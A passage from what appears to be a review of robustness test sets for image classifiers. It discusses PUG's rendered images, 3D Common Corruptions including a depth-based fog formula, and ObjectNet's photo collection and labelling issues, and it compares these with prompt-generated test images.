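| Model | ImageNet photographs | Size varies | Texture varies | Background varies | Light varies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 29.5% | 13.6% |
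| Swin | 83.6% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 19.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 43.1% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 6.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 4.3% |

*PUG* reports no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and on the rendered images across the 11 models tested. Swin beats DINOv2 on every factor, although it is slightly less accurate on photographs.

The named factors alone can't explain such large drops from ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 loses more than half its accuracy even when only the object's size varies, so some of the loss probably comes from the rendered objects themselves. The comparison with ImageNet therefore has the same flaw as it does for ImageNet-D. Comparing the same object across several settings avoids this flaw, and is easy to do with a rendered set.

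Rendering one image took about a second on a graphics processor. Obtaining the 3D models, which the researchers bought or took from an online collection, is the larger burden. To test a classifier on a knitted backpack, somebody has to find or build a 3D backpack and a knitted surface, whereas a generative model needs only the prompt "a knitted backpack".

#### Adding depth to existing photographs

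Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used 3D information to make corruptions like ImageNet-C's more realistic. When a real camera moves sideways, nearby objects blur more than distant ones, but ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture equally. Most of their 20 corruptions take the distance to each point into account. Their fog, for example, follows a standard optical formula:

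I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)), where t(x) = e^(−β · d(x))

R(x) is the original brightness at pixel x, A is the brightness of the fog, d(x) is the distance to the point shown at that pixel, and β sets how thick the fog is. For example, suppose two points have brightness 0.2, in fog with A = 0.9 and β = 0.1 per metre. The point 2 metres away changes to 0.33, so it is still dark, while the point 20 metres away changes to 0.81 and almost disappears.

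Simulating fog or blur requires only a depth map, which records the distance at each pixel. Adding light sources, changing the viewpoint or making objects hide one another requires a full 3D model of the scene. ImageNet's photographs come with neither, so Kar and colleagues used a neural network to estimate depth. To test the estimates, they corrupted 1,280 images of scanned rooms twice, once with estimated depth and once with true depth. A model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79.

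They checked realism by refocusing 200 images with their own method and with Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program. The errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's blur. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because After Effects also simulates a camera. Both checks also used a model that estimates the orientation of surfaces instead of one that names objects.

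Robust ResNet-50s and similar models ranked broadly the same on ImageNet photographs with these 3D corruptions as on ImageNet-C, but some gains were smaller. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment helped much less than it did on the original corruptions, and adversarial noise training no longer outperformed AugMix. Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern with ImageNet-C-bar. Like ImageNet-C, the 3D version leaves objects and settings unchanged and keeps the wrong labels when it uses single photographs.

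### New photographs: ObjectNet

Photographs are realistic, but people usually photograph objects in typical places and from typical angles. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph objects in less typical ways. A phone app named an object, such as a teapot, and the worker confirmed having one at home. The app then randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. It showed a box on the phone's screen in the required rotation, and the worker lined the object up with it. With few exceptions, workers were not shown an example of the object, so that they would not look for a typical one.

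The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000 after checking each by hand. About 23% were pictures of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object. At about 1.5 minutes per photograph and $10 an hour, the workers' pay comes to roughly $24,000. The time required was a bigger drawback. TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) reports that the project took nearly four years, mostly spent developing the method, and that one of the researchers said further collection would be fairly quick. Generated images would therefore save less money than the number of workers suggests, especially since they need checking too.

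#### What the controls explain

ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the overlapping classes, classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attributed much of this drop to the way the dataset varies backgrounds, rotations and camera angles. A ResNet-152's accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles.

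These gaps are probably too large, because the settings were ranked from best to worst separately for each class and the results were then averaged over the classes. With about 40 photographs per class in each room and an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points between the best and worst rooms. Averaging each room's accuracy over all classes before ranking would avoid the problem.

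The controls also don't keep the object the same. One worker's teapot in a kitchen is different from another's in a bedroom, so researchers can use ObjectNet to compare average accuracies across rooms, but they can't attribute a single failure to the room. They also can't use it to test many of ImageNet-D's nuisances. Workers photographed only movable household objects indoors, and they couldn't be expected to supply photos of a leather plunger or a bench in a swimming pool.

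#### One label for a cluttered room

Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) argued that this penalizes classifiers for naming another object in the picture. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and ran classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was roughly 20 to 30 percentage points higher than in Borji's own tests on whole photographs, and 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

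Cropping also makes the object larger and removes a misleading background, so some of that gain has nothing to do with the label. On ImageNet, cropping lowered EVA-02's accuracy, probably because the surroundings there are more typical. Borji still found a large gap between ObjectNet and ImageNet after cropping.

The two papers also differ on how hard the photographs are for people. Borji judged many of them difficult to recognize, whereas Barbu and colleagues reported that seven annotators were right about 95% of the time when asked which objects were present. That question allows several answers per picture, so it doesn't test whether people would choose the official label if they could give only one. A photograph of a teapot still shows a teapot when people struggle to recognize it, whereas a prompt for a teapot doesn't guarantee that the generated image will show one.

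### Comparison with generated images

None of these alternatives matches the range of scenes that prompts can describe, but most offer firmer labels or tighter control.

| Test images | Coverage | Control | Label certainty | Cost | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-C | six distortions, 16 broad classes | exact | high, except where the object is hidden | low | deliberately low |
| 3D Common Corruptions on ImageNet | image quality only | exact, apart from errors in estimated depth | same as ImageNet | low | fairly high |
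| PUG: ImageNet | 151 classes; pose, size, surface, light and background | exact | high, because the 3D model sets the label | low per image, high per new object | that of a video game |
| ObjectNet | household objects indoors | partial | high for presence, lower for a single answer | years to develop, then moderate | real photographs |
| Generated from prompts | anything the generator can draw | weak | low until people check | low, plus checking | often convincing, with detectable traces |
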